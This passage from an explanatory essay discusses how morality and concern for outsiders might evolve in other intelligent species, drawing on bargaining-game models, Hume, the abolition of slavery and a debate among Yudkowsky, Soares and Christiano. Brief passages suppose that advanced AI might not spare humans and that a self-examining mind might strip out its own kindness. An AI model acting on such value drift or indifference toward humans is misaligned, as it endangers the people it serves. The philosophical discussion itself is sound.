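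The even mix is therefore stable too, although everyone in it is worse off than under equal division. Two modest players leave a third of the cake uneaten, two greedy players lose all of it, and on average a third is wasted. Two species could play the same game and end up permanently in different states, as two populations could with tit-for-tat.

Skyrms simulated a version with a cake of ten slices, starting each run from a random mixture of demands. Equal division took over in 62 per cent of 10,000 runs. In another 27 per cent, the population settled into a mix of players demanding four slices and players demanding six. In 9 per cent the demands were three and seven, and in the remaining 2 per cent they were more unequal still. These percentages depend on the assumption that every starting mixture is equally likely, and we have no reason to think this is true of real populations.

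Assortment changes the result. Let e be the fraction of meetings in which players are certain to meet their own type, while the rest are random. Greedy players now do worse, because they get nothing from each other, and some of them disappear. The mix settles when greedy players again average 1/3:

(1 − e) × x × 2/3 = 1/3

where x is the modest fraction of the population. This gives x = 1/[2(1 − e)]. A rare mutant that demands half gets 1/2 whenever it meets its own type and whenever a random partner is modest, so it averages

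e/2 + (1 − e) × x/2 = e/2 + 1/4

The mutant does better than the others when e/2 + 1/4 > 1/3, that is, when e > 1/6. At e = 1/6, the mix has shifted to 60 per cent modest and 40 per cent greedy. Above 1/6, equal division can invade and is stable once established.

One sixth is not much. If players met their own type only because they played with relatives, the relatedness needed would be between that of cousins (1/8) and half-siblings (1/4). Playing with neighbours can have the same effect. In *Bargaining with Neighbors* (1999), Jason Alexander and Skyrms put the players on a grid and let each copy its most successful neighbour. Players who demanded half did well in small clusters, others copied them, and equal division almost always spread across the whole grid.

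Justin D'Arms, Robert Batterman and Krzysztof Górny objected in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice* (1998) that Skyrms had no good reason to assume this kind of assortment. Greedy players have the most to gain from avoiding one another and looking for modest partners. If they can, the unequal mix becomes harder to invade, because greedy players lose fewer cakes to each other. The objection is a good one for any species whose members can choose partners. But players who demand half also have a reason to seek each other out, so the outcome depends on who is better at finding the partners they want.

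The model also doesn't fully explain fairness. Bacteria could in principle play the game, but nobody would say that a bacterium that took half thought it had a right to half. Skyrms's players are also identical strangers who did nothing to earn the cake. Humans disagree about whether equal shares are fair when one hunter has done most of the work or has a sick child to feed, and the game gives no reason to expect other species to favor any particular answer.

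### When the players look different

In Skyrms's game, players cannot tell what sort of partner they have met. In *The Origins of Unfairness* (2019), the philosopher Cailin O'Connor studies what happens when they can see a difference between partners. Suppose half the players are blue and half are green, colour has no effect on strength or need, and players learn from experience or by copying others of their own colour. They can now demand one share from blue partners and a different share from green ones.

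Three arrangements between the two colours are stable. Both sides can demand half of the cake, blue players can demand 2/3 and green players 1/3, or green players can demand 2/3 and blue players 1/3. If blue players get the larger share, a green player who holds out for half gets nothing, and a blue player who offers an equal split gets 1/2 instead of 2/3, so nobody gains by changing alone. Players of the same colour can still share equally with each other.

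The unequal arrangement also wastes nothing, unlike the mix of modest and greedy players. Players use colour to decide which demand to make, so each greedy demand meets a modest one. The average share is 1/2, the same as under equal division, so a fairer population would do no better overall.

O'Connor finds that populations often reach one of the unequal arrangements from random starting points, even though neither group begins with more power or any prejudice against the other. A small chance difference in early demands is enough, since other players learn to respond to it. She also describes conditions in which a minority is likely to get less. Its members meet the majority much more often than the majority meets them, so they learn sooner how to deal with the other group. If asking for little is safest early on, they settle into doing so, and the majority then learns to ask for more.

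The players in these models have no sense of justice that could make them refuse a bad deal. A green player with a conscience might resent getting a third and persuade others to hold out together. But a conscience could also make the arrangement last longer if adults taught children that green people ought to be content with a third, much as human societies have taught that women, servants and low castes ought to be content with less.

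Members of most intelligent species would differ visibly from one another. They might have sexes, castes like those of termites, or life stages as different as a caterpillar and a butterfly. In the model, being blue or green need not be related to ability, so we have reason to expect unequal rules in many species but cannot predict who would benefit. A species of hermaphrodites, like most land snails, would have no separate sexes to treat unequally, but its members could still base unequal rules on some other difference.

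### Which rules would recur

The best candidates for moral rules that differently evolved species would share are rules against attacking or cheating the companions an individual depends on. Without such rules, animals able to plan could hardly stay together in a group, since each would constantly have to guard against the others. This prediction holds for Street's lions and bonobos, and also for a bee-like species if its members' interests differ enough to tempt them to break the rules. Species could still differ in whom the rules protect. Intelligent lions, for example, might forbid killing any adult of the pride but leave the cubs unprotected.

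Some rule about honesty is nearly as likely in any species with language. Children learn what words mean by hearing people use them mostly truthfully, and if speakers lied half the time, nobody would have a reason to listen. Promises are useful for the same reason to any species that plans ahead with partners. Rolston chose good questions for the aliens, although a species could value honesty among friends and still admire a clever lie to a rival, as many humans have.

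We can expect species whose members recognise one another and meet often to have a rule of returning favours, and species that build or store things to have rules protecting owners. A parental duty to look after children should be common among species with a long childhood, but it might fall on the whole group if parents could not tell which young were theirs. A rule of equal shares is fairly likely between partners who are alike and have done the same work. It is much less likely between visibly different groups, where humans have often failed to agree on it.

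Rules about sex, food, disgust and the treatment of the dead are the least likely to match ours. They depend on how a species reproduces, what it can digest and which diseases it catches, and they already vary a great deal among humans. Most of these differences would seem strange but not threatening. Anyone living under the rules would care more about how they weighed an individual's life against the good of the group. Humans have strong reasons to resist being sacrificed for others, because they mostly raise their own children and pursue their own plans. Workers in a colony with a single breeding mother would have weaker reasons, and they might consider it selfish to object.

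## Concern for outsiders and strangers

A species could follow every rule that protects companions and still treat everyone else as Kupperman's Throgs treat humans. Impartial concern would prevent this, but it is the hardest part of morality to predict.

The evolutionary explanations of helping give little reason to expect concern for outsiders. Someone who sends money for famine relief on another continent is unlikely to be related to the people it feeds or to meet them, so neither kinship nor reciprocity explains the gift. The gift might improve her reputation, but only if her neighbours already approve of helping outsiders. If they think it disloyal, her reputation will suffer.

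### Creatures too weak to resist

The philosopher David Hume, in *Of Justice* (1751), imagined a rational species that lived among humans but was so much weaker in body and mind that it could never resist us or make us feel its resentment. He thought "the laws of humanity" would bind us to treat these creatures gently, but we would owe them no justice. They would have to hand over whatever we wanted, and only our compassion would restrain us.

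Hume used "justice" mostly to mean rules about property and promises. He thought people adopt these rules because they are useful, and he tested the idea by imagining different circumstances. If nature supplied everything anyone wanted, nobody would bother to divide things into mine and yours. After a shipwreck, nobody calls it theft when survivors grab whatever might keep them alive. The rules are also useless to someone far stronger than his neighbours, because he loses nothing by taking what they have. *Hume on Resentment* therefore reads Hume as limiting true society to rough equals, whose interests help to shape its conventions.

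Hume thought that humans already had this relation to animals. He added that Europeans had been tempted to think themselves just as superior to the native peoples of America, and had abandoned justice and even humanity in dealing with them. He also wrote that men in many countries had reduced women to something like slavery, though he thought women could usually use their charm to win back a share of society's rights. In both cases, people with power wrongly treated others as if they belonged to the weaker species.

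Hume's distinction helps predict what other species would be like. Self-interest can produce justice among equals, so we can expect some form of justice wherever intelligent creatures deal with each other regularly. Hume thought it spreads because families need rules, groups of families need more, and separate societies that begin to trade find it useful to extend the rules to each other. Joseph Henrich and colleagues (2010) found some support for this in 15 societies that included foragers, herders and farmers. In communities that bought more of their food, people tended to give more to an anonymous member when dividing money. But trade gives no reason to extend the rules to creatures with nothing to offer. They depend on kindness, which Hume took for granted in humans and which another species might lack.

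### Generous at home and hostile abroad

Selection might produce kindness to companions and hostility to outsiders together. In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, Choi and Bowles (2007) simulated 20 groups of foragers with 26 members each. Individuals could inherit altruism, which made them contribute to their own group, and parochialism, which made them hostile to other groups.

| Type | Within the group | Towards other groups |
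|---|---|---|
| Parochial altruist | Contributes | Hostile, and fights in wars |
| Parochial non-altruist | Does not contribute | Hostile, but will not risk fighting |
| Tolerant altruist | Contributes | Trades peacefully |
| Tolerant non-altruist | Does not contribute | Trades peacefully |

Altruism and parochialism both lower an individual's payoff. An altruist gives up 0.01 units to produce 0.02, but the whole group shares the 0.02, so the altruist gets back less than 0.001. When two groups meet peacefully, a tolerant member gains 0.001 from trade with each tolerant member of the other group, up to 0.026 in all, and a parochial member gains nothing. Without war, selfish, tolerant members would do best in every group.

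A meeting is more likely to turn hostile if either group has many parochial members. If each group is 90 per cent tolerant, the chance of hostility is 19 per cent (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). Evenly matched groups avoid battle, so the chance that a hostile meeting leads to war equals the difference between the two groups' shares of fighters. If fighters make up 70 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of the other, that chance is 30 per cent. War kills 14 per cent of the fighters on both sides. If the stronger side wins, it also kills three quarters of the surviving losers and fills their land with its own young.

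The simulated population spent most of its time in one of two states. In the peaceful state, only 4 per cent of individuals were fighters and 24 per cent of meetings were hostile. In the warlike state, two thirds were fighters, three quarters of meetings were hostile, and war killed 3.6 per cent of the population each generation. Choi and Bowles cite an estimate of the death rate from war among early humans that is more than three times as high. The population could pass from peace to war in fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years.

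Almost any fighter would have left more offspring by being tolerant or selfish. Fighters still spread because of assortment. Groups with many fighters mostly fought groups with few, so the gains from victory went mainly to other fighters.

Tolerant altruists, the type nearest to impartial concern, did worst in the simulation. Bownds (2007) quotes commentators who called them "philanthropists" and said they were even rarer than the parochial non-altruists, or "bullies". But even the tolerant altruists contribute only to their own group, and they profit from trading with outsiders. Nobody in the model makes a sacrifice for an outsider, so the simulation cannot show how often impartial concern would evolve.

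Some human behaviour fits the model. In an experiment in Papua New Guinea, Helen Bernhard, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher (2006) found that people gave more to members of their own language group. They also punished ungenerosity towards a member of their group more severely when the offender was an outsider. But Choi and Bowles acknowledge that nobody has found the genes in their model, and that teaching and upbringing can redirect or override hostility to outsiders. Researchers also disagree about how common early war was. Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg (2013) found that individuals acting alone were responsible for more than half of the 148 lethal incidents they examined in 21 mobile foraging societies.

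If the model is right about human history, the process that made people generous to their companions also made them dangerous to outsiders, so impartial concern must have had another cause.

### Concern as an accident

The biologist George Williams, who in the 1960s helped discredit the idea that traits evolve for the good of the species, thought this further cause was an accident. Thomas Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, had argued in 1893 that ethical progress depends on fighting the natural process that produced us. In *Huxley's Evolution and Ethics in Sociobiological Perspective* (1988), Williams went further and described natural selection as "a process for maximizing short-sighted selfishness". He then had to explain how selection could produce an animal that sometimes gives to strangers, and even to other animals.

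Williams answered that a trait can later be used in ways that played no part in its selection. Human ancestors evolved hands that could grip and rotate because they swung through trees, and people now use those hands to turn doorknobs. In the same way, Williams thought, people can use abilities that evolved for favouring relatives and making selfish bargains to help anyone at all. In his *Reply to Comments on "Huxley's Evolution and Ethics in Sociobiological Perspective"*, also from 1988, he called morality "an accidental capability" produced by a process that normally works against its use.

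Williams gave manipulation as one way people could come to help strangers. Selection cannot favour a gift that brings the giver nothing, but it can favour skill at persuading others to make such gifts. He thought that, biologically, an anonymous blood donor who answers a public appeal is as much a victim of manipulation as someone who makes sacrifices for a tyrant. Language makes this kind of persuasion far more powerful. But he recognised that people who can be persuaded to serve humanity can also be persuaded to serve a master race. Openness to persuasion is therefore no reason to expect a species to be kind rather than fanatical.

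In *Befriending an Amoral Nature* (1988), the theologian John Cobb answered that people should try to extend their feeling of kinship to the whole human race rather than treat that feeling as the enemy of justice. In *Comments on George Williams's Essay on Morality and Nature* (1988), Sarah Blaffer Hrdy doubted that anyone could devise a widely acceptable morality free of the legacy of kin selection. Williams agreed with Cobb that widening the circle of sympathy takes constant effort, which suggests that a species could easily stop making the effort.

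In *The God Delusion* (2006), the biologist Richard Dawkins described kindness to strangers as a misfiring. A reed warbler feeds any chick that gapes in its nest, which usually helps its own young but also leads it to feed cuckoo chicks. Dawkins suggested that human ancestors lived in small bands where nearly everyone they met was a relative or someone they would meet again, so a general urge to be kind served their genes well enough. People still feel that urge in cities full of strangers, just as they still feel sexual desire when they use contraception, and Dawkins called such impulses "blessed, precious mistakes".

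Some kindness to strangers may not be a mistake. Andrew Delton, Max Krasnow, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby argued in 2011 that selection can favour generosity even when people think they will never meet again, because they might be wrong. With the payoffs of the repeated game described earlier, helping a stranger is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lasting partnership is above 1 in 18. This might explain why people leave tips in roadside cafés. It does not explain concern for cattle or for famine victims overseas, so the misfiring account is still plausible in those cases.

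But the misfiring account does not explain why concern widened when it did. Ancient Rome had perhaps a million inhabitants, most of them strangers to each other, yet crowds gathered to watch people and animals die in the arena. If living among strangers were enough to make an ancestral urge misfire, Romans should have felt concern for strangers too.

Soares suggests that evolution could produce wide concern under three conditions. An animal's success must depend on more than its family. Animals must be unable to work out exactly how much each interaction benefits them, so that they rely on a broader habit of caring. And selection must not have had time to narrow that habit.

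The first two conditions probably hold for many social animals. A rough calculation shows what the last one requires. Suppose wide concern reduces a person's number of offspring by 1 per cent and children take after their parents. Selection would then take about 440 generations, or 11,000 years, to reduce the share of people with wide concern from 90 per cent to 10 per cent. If wide concern reduced offspring by only 0.1 per cent, this would take about 110,000 years. Humans went from the first farming villages to spacecraft in about 12,000 years, so selection may not have had long enough. An equally intelligent species that lived in crowded towns for half a million years before it invented writing might have lost any concern that brought no benefit.

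Soares guesses, with great uncertainty, that many intelligent species would trade with us grudgingly and kill us if we were weaker, while a smaller number would be friendly. In Hume's terms, most would have justice but not humanity. The answer also depends on how much concern is needed. A powerful species might spare us if it cared even slightly, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano counts that much concern as kindness.

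### An argument without a boundary

Other writers think people come to care about outsiders by reasoning. Darwin wrote in *The Descent of Man* that as tribes unite into nations, each person can see by the simplest reasoning that they should extend sympathy to everyone in the nation. After that, he thought, "only an artificial barrier" stops sympathy from reaching people of all nations and races. He believed concern for animals was one of the last steps.

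The philosopher Peter Singer developed a similar idea in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). Someone who has to defend his conduct in public must give a reason that others can accept, and he can't just say that it benefits him, because anyone could say the same. Williams gives the example of a chief of the eastern Mohawks who wants a trade agreement with the western Mohawks and must argue that it would benefit all Mohawks. Plato, for similar reasons, urged concern for all Greeks, not only Athenians. Once people argue this way, somebody can ask why the circle should stop at Mohawks or Greeks, and appealing to the interests of one's own group is no better an answer than appealing to one's own interests. Singer compared beginning to reason with stepping onto an escalator whose end is out of sight.

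Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer made a stronger claim in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014). They defended Sidgwick's principle that one individual's good is no more important, from the point of view of the universe, than anyone else's. Selection would hardly favour belief in this principle, because people who acted on it would give away resources that could have supported their own children. De Lazari-Radek and Singer conclude that people arrive at impartial benevolence by reasoning, which selection favoured for its practical uses and which also lets people do advanced mathematics. If they are right, we would expect any species that reasons well enough to arrive at impartial benevolence too.

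People in several parts of the world have reached something like impartial concern. In China in the fifth century BC, Mozi taught that people should care about other families and other states as they do about their own. The Stoics of Greece and Rome thought of all humans as fellow citizens, and Buddhist texts teach goodwill to all living beings. But the philosopher Mencius objected that Mozi's teaching amounted to denying one's father, and Mozi's school died out within a few centuries. Careful thinkers may often arrive at impartial concern without persuading many others.

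The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions people who conclude that they should impoverish themselves to help distant strangers, or even that humans should stop having children. It is hard to see how evolved biases could have produced those beliefs. Someone who learns that evolution has disposed her to favour her own group can also decide that the favouritism is unjustified. These are good reasons to think reflection can widen moral concern, but reflection could also narrow it.

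A man who would pull a drowning child out of a pond but ignores children dying abroad could make his attitudes consistent by caring about all of them or about none. Soares raised this possibility for AI systems, and it applies to any mind that examines its own motives. A creature might notice that it feels kind only when someone is in front of it, decide this is a flaw, and try to get rid of the kindness. Or it might study game theory, conclude that sympathy is just a way to make allies, and look for a better one.

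The stronger feeling need not win, either. Soares describes someone who enjoys sneering at rival groups but has a slight doubt about it, and who stops after thinking it over. The doubt happened to make this person kinder, but another mind might give up kindness because of an equally slight doubt. Humans have some protection against this, because they cannot stop feeling pity just by deciding to. A species that could redesign its own mind would not have that protection.

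People can also consistently care about some people and not others. A Mohawk chief and a Greek can agree that everyone should put their own people first. Sidgwick himself thought it was just as rational to pursue one's own happiness as the happiness of all, and he never resolved the conflict. De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that evolution explains why self-interest seems so compelling, which is a reason to distrust it. Even if they are right, their reply makes it harder to predict that other species would become impartial, since self-interest would presumably seem compelling to them too.

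The argument from reason is therefore most convincing for a species that already has sympathy and does not want to lose it. If its members noticed that they were ignoring some suffering, their sympathy would give them a motive to care more, beyond the wish to be consistent.

### When outsiders seem safe

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue that humans evolved a flexible response to outsiders rather than a fixed hostility. In their view, people tend to become exclusive when outsiders seem to bring disease, violence or competition for scarce resources, and can become more inclusive when these threats recede. Such flexibility is common in nature. Some water fleas, for example, grow a protective helmet only if the water contains chemical traces of predators.

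Buchanan and Powell's account explains how concern can widen or shrink within a few years, far too quickly for genes to change. It also explains why propagandists describe minorities as vermin or parasites. Such descriptions make even people who are safe feel threatened. Before and during the Rwandan genocide of 1994, broadcasters on a popular radio station called Tutsi people cockroaches.

But safety only removes a reason for hostility. Buchanan and Powell do not think safety alone makes people care about outsiders, and they also give institutions and moral argument an important role. Eighteenth-century Britain shows why more than safety is needed. It was one of the richest and most secure countries in the world, yet its ships carried roughly three million Africans into slavery before the trade ended.

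If Buchanan and Powell are right, many intelligent species might become more inclusive once farming, medicine and law had made their lives safer. But they would need to have inherited a flexible response to strangers. Many ants recognize members of other colonies of their own species by smell and attack them, and an intelligent species with a similar reflex might keep attacking strangers however safe it became.

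### Was the end of slavery likely?

The abolition of slavery is the most closely studied case of people extending concern to outsiders. Slavery had existed in many societies for thousands of years, and very few people had proposed ending it everywhere. In 1787 twelve men, nine of them Quakers, founded a committee in London to campaign against the slave trade. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and passed a law in 1833 to end slavery in most of the British Empire.

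Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape (1999) estimated that Britain's campaign against the slave trade cost it nearly 2 per cent of national income a year for sixty years. If they are even roughly right, Britain paid a great deal for a policy that mainly benefited foreigners. The campaign would be weak evidence of concern for outsiders if slavery had already stopped making money. Eric Williams argued in 1944 that Britain turned against slavery as the Caribbean plantations declined, but Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the plantations were thriving when Parliament banned the trade.

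Christopher Leslie Brown argues in *Moral Capital* (2006) that the British abolitionist movement might easily never have happened. Many people in Britain had disliked slavery for decades without doing anything about it. During the American War of Independence, each side accused the other of hypocrisy over slavery, and opposing the slave trade became a way for the British to show that they deserved their empire. If the American colonies had stayed in the empire, abolitionists would also have faced a larger group of slaveholders.

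The philosopher William MacAskill drew on Brown's work in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He asked whether abolition was like electricity, which almost any advanced society would adopt, or like neckties, which spread around the world but might easily not have. He thought it could well be closer to neckties. Many later abolitions were not independent of the first ones, because Britain used treaties and warships to press other countries into giving up the slave trade.

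People who think abolition was likely point to places where it began separately from the British campaign. Vermont banned adult slavery in its constitution of 1777, and Pennsylvania began to phase slavery out in 1780. In Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, enslaved people rebelled in 1791, and France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, though Napoleon restored it eight years later. Historians have also proposed causes that did not depend on one war. Thomas Haskell argued in 1985 that long-distance trade taught people to think about the remote effects of their actions, which made it harder to feel innocent of suffering overseas. If he is right, a campaign that had failed in the 1780s might still have succeeded a few decades later.

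Neither side has proved its case. Quakers in Pennsylvania and London wrote to each other, and French abolitionists knew the British ones, so these movements did not arise independently. Industry did not make slavery useless either, since Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union both used forced labour on a huge scale. But Brown's evidence is mostly about how and when one movement began, so it is weaker evidence that slavery would still be legal today if that movement had failed. It does count against the idea that reasoning alone widens concern, because philosophers had been defending the equal worth of all humans for some two thousand years before the committee met in London.

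Enslaved people also had more power than Hume's imaginary species. Tens of thousands of them revolted in Jamaica in 1831 and 1832, which helped convince Parliament that slavery could not last. Abolition therefore resulted partly from their ability to make their resentment felt, and partly from the concern of people who had nothing to fear from them.

### How far concern reaches now

*Universalism: Global Evidence*, a recent paper by Alexander Cappelen, Benjamin Enke and Bertil Tungodden, compares the breadth of people's concern across 60 countries. In their survey, 64,000 people divided hypothetical sums of money between a stranger and a member of one of their own groups. The answers varied widely within and between countries, and the researchers linked more equal division to experience of democracy.

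Kelly Kirkland and colleagues (2023) asked people in 36 countries how much moral concern they felt for others, from relatives to foreigners, animals and plants. Concern was narrower among people who generally distrusted others, thought their society was breaking down, or believed it was very unequal. A country's actual income inequality made no clear difference. Shawn Rhoads, Abigail Marsh and colleagues (2021) compared countries on seven kinds of altruism, including blood donation, kidney donation, charity and the treatment of animals. Altruism tended to be more common where people were more satisfied with their lives.

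These results fit Buchanan and Powell's view that people extend moral concern to more outsiders when they feel secure, but the results are only correlations. Distrust may narrow people's concern, but people who care little about each other may also give one another good reason for distrust.

Animals are the closest real equivalent of Hume's weaker species, because they cannot bargain, vote or organise a revolt. Britain passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822, and many countries now have broader laws against animal cruelty. Yet people kill more than 80 billion land animals for food every year, most of them chickens. Many people who would be horrified to see someone kick a dog buy meat from animals that spent their lives in crowded sheds. They may have the concern that Hume described, but it restrains them much less when the animals are out of sight and the meat is cheap.

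Part of this neglect seems to be learned. Matti Wilks, Lucius Caviola, Guy Kahane and Paul Bloom (2021) asked children aged five to nine and adults to choose between saving people and saving animals. Most children would save a hundred dogs over one person, while most adults would save the person. The children may have understood the stakes less well than the adults, but they showed no sign of an inborn belief that any human matters more than any number of animals.

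Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Singer (2020) tested whether argument can widen concern for animals. They assigned 1,332 university students to study either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of giving to charity. Each group read a philosophical article and discussed it in class, and the researchers then examined campus restaurant receipts for 495 students. The share of purchases containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent among those who had studied the ethics of meat, and stayed at 52 per cent in the other group. A single class changed what some students bought, at least for a while. Most of the students had presumably grown up thinking it wrong to be cruel to animals, so the article could appeal to a concern they already had. It might have had no effect on readers who had never felt sorry for an animal.

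## Estimating from one known case

Humans are the only species known to have a conscience or impartial concern, so any estimate of how common such species are has to rely on one example. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Paul Christiano have argued about how much that example shows. Their dispute was about whether advanced AI would spare humans, but much of what they wrote also applies to species that evolved elsewhere. Yudkowsky thinks few of those species would be kind to us. Christiano thinks nobody has good grounds for saying so, especially if slight kindness counts.

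### A miracle with an explanation

Yudkowsky's essay *The Gift We Give to Tomorrow* (2008) is a dialogue about how natural selection, a mindless process, could produce creatures that love. One speaker keeps asking how this was possible. The other gives the familiar explanations that love within families evolved because relatives share genes, and love between friends because hunter-gatherers needed loyal allies.

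The hardest case to explain is Gandhi, who tried to serve people whether or not they served him. The explanation is that humans argue about what everyone should do, appealing to feelings about fairness, duty and pain. These arguments, combined with people's tendency to prefer simple principles, can lead someone to conclude that one should never hurt people.

The questioner still finds it amazing that evolution produced creatures who praise love instead of hate. The other speaker replies that humans judge evolution's results by values that evolution gave them, and then marvel that their "values coincide with themselves". The two agree that love could be called a moral miracle, in the sense that it is wonderful by human standards but needs no special cause.

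We can't infer from this how often love would evolve. Every lottery draw has a complete physical explanation, yet any particular set of winning numbers is very unlikely. But the essay does correct the common intuition that something as precious as love must be either extremely rare or somehow built into nature, because the value we place on a trait is not evidence for either.

The explanation of Gandhi also suggests how another species' morality might differ from ours. If its members liked simple principles as much as we do but felt more strongly about loyalty than about pain, they might adopt a rule to always obey the founder of their colony.

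### A guess of 5 per cent

Yudkowsky later gave a rough estimate in an August 2023 debate with the engineer George Hotz, who asked whether humans would be dead if aliens turned up. Yudkowsky answered that if he knew nothing else about the aliens, he might give them "something like a five percent chance of being nice", according to a reader's transcription in the comments on *Summary of and Thoughts on the Hotz Yudkowsky Debate*.

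In his debate with Hotz, Yudkowsky did not derive the figure or define "nice", and Hotz did not ask him to. Miessler (2023), in *Thoughts on the Eliezer vs. Hotz AI Safety Debate*, complained that they failed to isolate their disagreements. Christiano used the same figure when he summarised Yudkowsky's view that year, so Yudkowsky probably meant it, but the figure is still a guess.

Yudkowsky's reasons are clearer than his number. He has listed about ten features of human history that he thinks made humans kind. In Christiano's summary, they include the following:

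- Human ancestors needed to trade favours.
- They were not clever enough to keep exact accounts of favours and kinship, so they relied on general goodwill.
- The people around them were usually allies.
- They used empathy to understand each other.
- They came to believe in religions and in moral truths for reasons peculiar to their history.
- Selection had little time to act on them after they became clever enough to replace kindness with calculation.

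Yudkowsky concludes that another species would probably not follow a similar path. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith paraphrases him as saying that niceness is "very contingent and specific to humans, or at least to evolved creatures". The qualification "or at least to evolved creatures" matters a lot, because many social species would probably share some items on the list, such as having allies for neighbours. Empathy and the timing of selection are better candidates for what made humans unusual.

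Soares's 2022 guesses are more detailed. Besides expecting grudging traders to outnumber friendly species, he guessed that most species would not be glad to find us. They would rather have stopped humans from spreading into space and had our share of the galaxies for themselves. But he also expected evolved species to have more in common with us than a mind produced in some very different way would, and he thought deliberately cruel species were fairly rare.

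He put the odds that many advanced species are conscious at only one to two or one to three, and gave a one in four chance that his thinking on the question contained huge mistakes. If he is right about consciousness, many species could not sympathise by sharing another's pain, because they would feel none themselves. They might still have goals that included the welfare of others.

Soares also imagines a species of intelligent ants that would happily lay eggs in human corpses and keeps the peace only because humans are well defended. He thinks humans would be fond of the ants anyway. He doesn't expect war with such a species, because he thinks two civilisations at the limits of technology would gain more from trade than from fighting. A 5 per cent chance that a species is nice therefore doesn't imply a 95 per cent chance of extermination, unless one side is much weaker.

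### How little kindness would be enough

Christiano's 2023 reply changed what they were estimating. He defined kindness as the share of its resources that a species would use to help weak agents get what they want, where an agent is anything that acts on its preferences. He was interested in tiny shares, such as a millionth. A species that kind would make no real sacrifice for humans, but it might leave us somewhere to live if doing so took almost none of its resources.

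He thinks humans easily meet this standard of kindness. People kill cows for meat, but they would not kill them for no reason, and many people care a little about what cows want. The world economy produces more than $100 trillion a year, so a millionth of it is a little over $100 million. The RSPCA, the main animal welfare charity in England and Wales, alone spends more than that.

Another participant in the discussion doubted that humans were such a good example. He said he would give a large part of his money to end factory farming, yet would not mind a future with no chickens. Someone with these views would be unlikely to treat a weaker species cruelly, but might let it die out.

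The low threshold makes it hard for selection to remove kindness. Suppose slight kindness reduces a person's number of offspring by one part in a million. By the same calculation as for wide concern, selection would take about 4.4 million generations, or 110 million years, to cut the share of people who have it from 90 to 10 per cent. In a population much smaller than a million, genetic drift would matter more than selection.

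But selection that is too weak to remove a trait can't explain why the trait is there, so slight kindness towards the powerless would have to be a by-product of something else. Christiano thinks such a by-product is likely in a mind with many loosely connected desires, because each desire is another chance for some concern about weak creatures to appear.

Such a mind would have as many chances to develop cruelty. Another participant asked why a mind with a trace of kindness would not also take slight pleasure in its enemies' suffering or in having power over others. Christiano answered that he was arguing only against the prediction of complete indifference. His argument is therefore a reason to think a powerful species would be more likely to take some interest in us, but it doesn't show that we would welcome that interest.

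He found one item on Yudkowsky's list compelling, the short time that selection had to act on humans after they became intelligent. But he thought more time would have made humans less kind only if kindness put them at a disadvantage. A species that has been intelligent for a million years might therefore have lost any generosity to strangers that put its members at a disadvantage, but kept small kindnesses.

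### Help that the recipient might not want

Soares replied that "helping weak agents get what they want" could mean many different things, most of which would turn out badly for the weak agents. For example, a powerful species might grant humans wishes, and only the most careful humans would avoid ruining themselves. It is also unclear how anyone would satisfy a baby's preferences, or whether that would include letting it grow up.

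He doubted that even humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He thought that if we met a young alien civilisation, we would not just give its members what they wanted, but would be tempted to teach them the meaning of friendship. A species can spend a large share of its resources on others and still be acting on its own idea of what is good for them.

Christiano answered that most people who wanted to help some creatures, and found that the creatures hated it, would try something else. Respecting someone's preferences usually includes respecting their independence. Soares said he worried less about creatures that objected than about those that agreed to each step and ended up somewhere they would never have chosen at the start.

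The history of human kindness gives both Christiano and Soares some support. People who love dogs have bred pugs with faces so flat that many struggle to breathe. In Canada, from the nineteenth century until the 1990s, governments and churches sent about 150,000 Indigenous children to residential schools, often claiming that it was for the children's own good. The schools punished children for speaking their own languages, and thousands died. These examples favor Soares on whether we would live as we wished. But people who say they want to help others do not usually kill them all, which favors Christiano on whether we would survive.

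Peter Turchin, who studies the history of warfare, is more pessimistic than either of them. He notes that people usually have to convince themselves that their enemies are not really human before they can exterminate them. Aliens would not need to, because we would be a different species. He thinks aliens that evolved under similar pressures would probably have no qualms about wiping us out. Even aliens that held all life sacred might destroy human cultures whose practices they found repugnant.

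Some kinds of concern would avoid this danger. Carlsmith describes niceness as giving some weight to other agents' preferences because they are theirs, and he connects it with the tolerance that people in liberal societies show their neighbours. He imagines law-abiding people who love making paperclips and store them in their own backyards. Their neighbours might think this wasteful but still believe they had no right to interfere. A species with this attitude could spare us without knowing what was good for us. But Carlsmith doesn't claim that many other kinds of mind would develop it.

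Moral concern also might not favor creatures that already exist. Oliver Habryka, who took part in the same discussion, said that after long reflection he might give no special weight to existing beings over better ones that could replace them. Christiano doubted that most humans would reason that way. A species that did could care deeply about welfare and still replace us with happier beings.

### Do the causes multiply or add up?

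Christiano also criticised how Yudkowsky used his list of causes. The list makes kindness look improbable if every item on it was necessary. Christiano thought the items looked more like separate influences, each of which made humans somewhat kinder.

Some invented figures, which neither of them used, show how much depends on this. Suppose there are ten causes, and another intelligent species has a 0.74 chance of having each one, independently of the others. If kindness requires all ten, the chance that the species is kind is

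0.74<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.049

or about 5 per cent. Now suppose that each cause adds the same amount of kindness, and that humans have all ten. The average species then has 7.4 of the causes, and 98 per cent of species have at least five, which makes them at least half as kind as humans.

Species are more alike when kindness has more causes of this sort, because the missing and present causes average out. If kindness had only one cause, 26 per cent of species would have no kindness, but with ten causes, only about one species in 700,000 would have none.

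Christiano also argued that people compile such lists by looking for things that made humans kind, so the lists leave out causes that humans happen to lack. For example, if adults of another species could not recognise their own young, they might feel tender towards every child they met. A species could lack half the human causes of kindness and have several of its own.

But choosing the list this way also guarantees that humans have every cause on it, and nobody knows how many a typical species would have. If the chance of having each cause were 0.1 instead of 0.74, about 65 per cent of species would have at least one, but only about one in 600 would have five or more. Christiano could then be right that slight kindness is common, even if Yudkowsky is also right that few species would strike us as nice.

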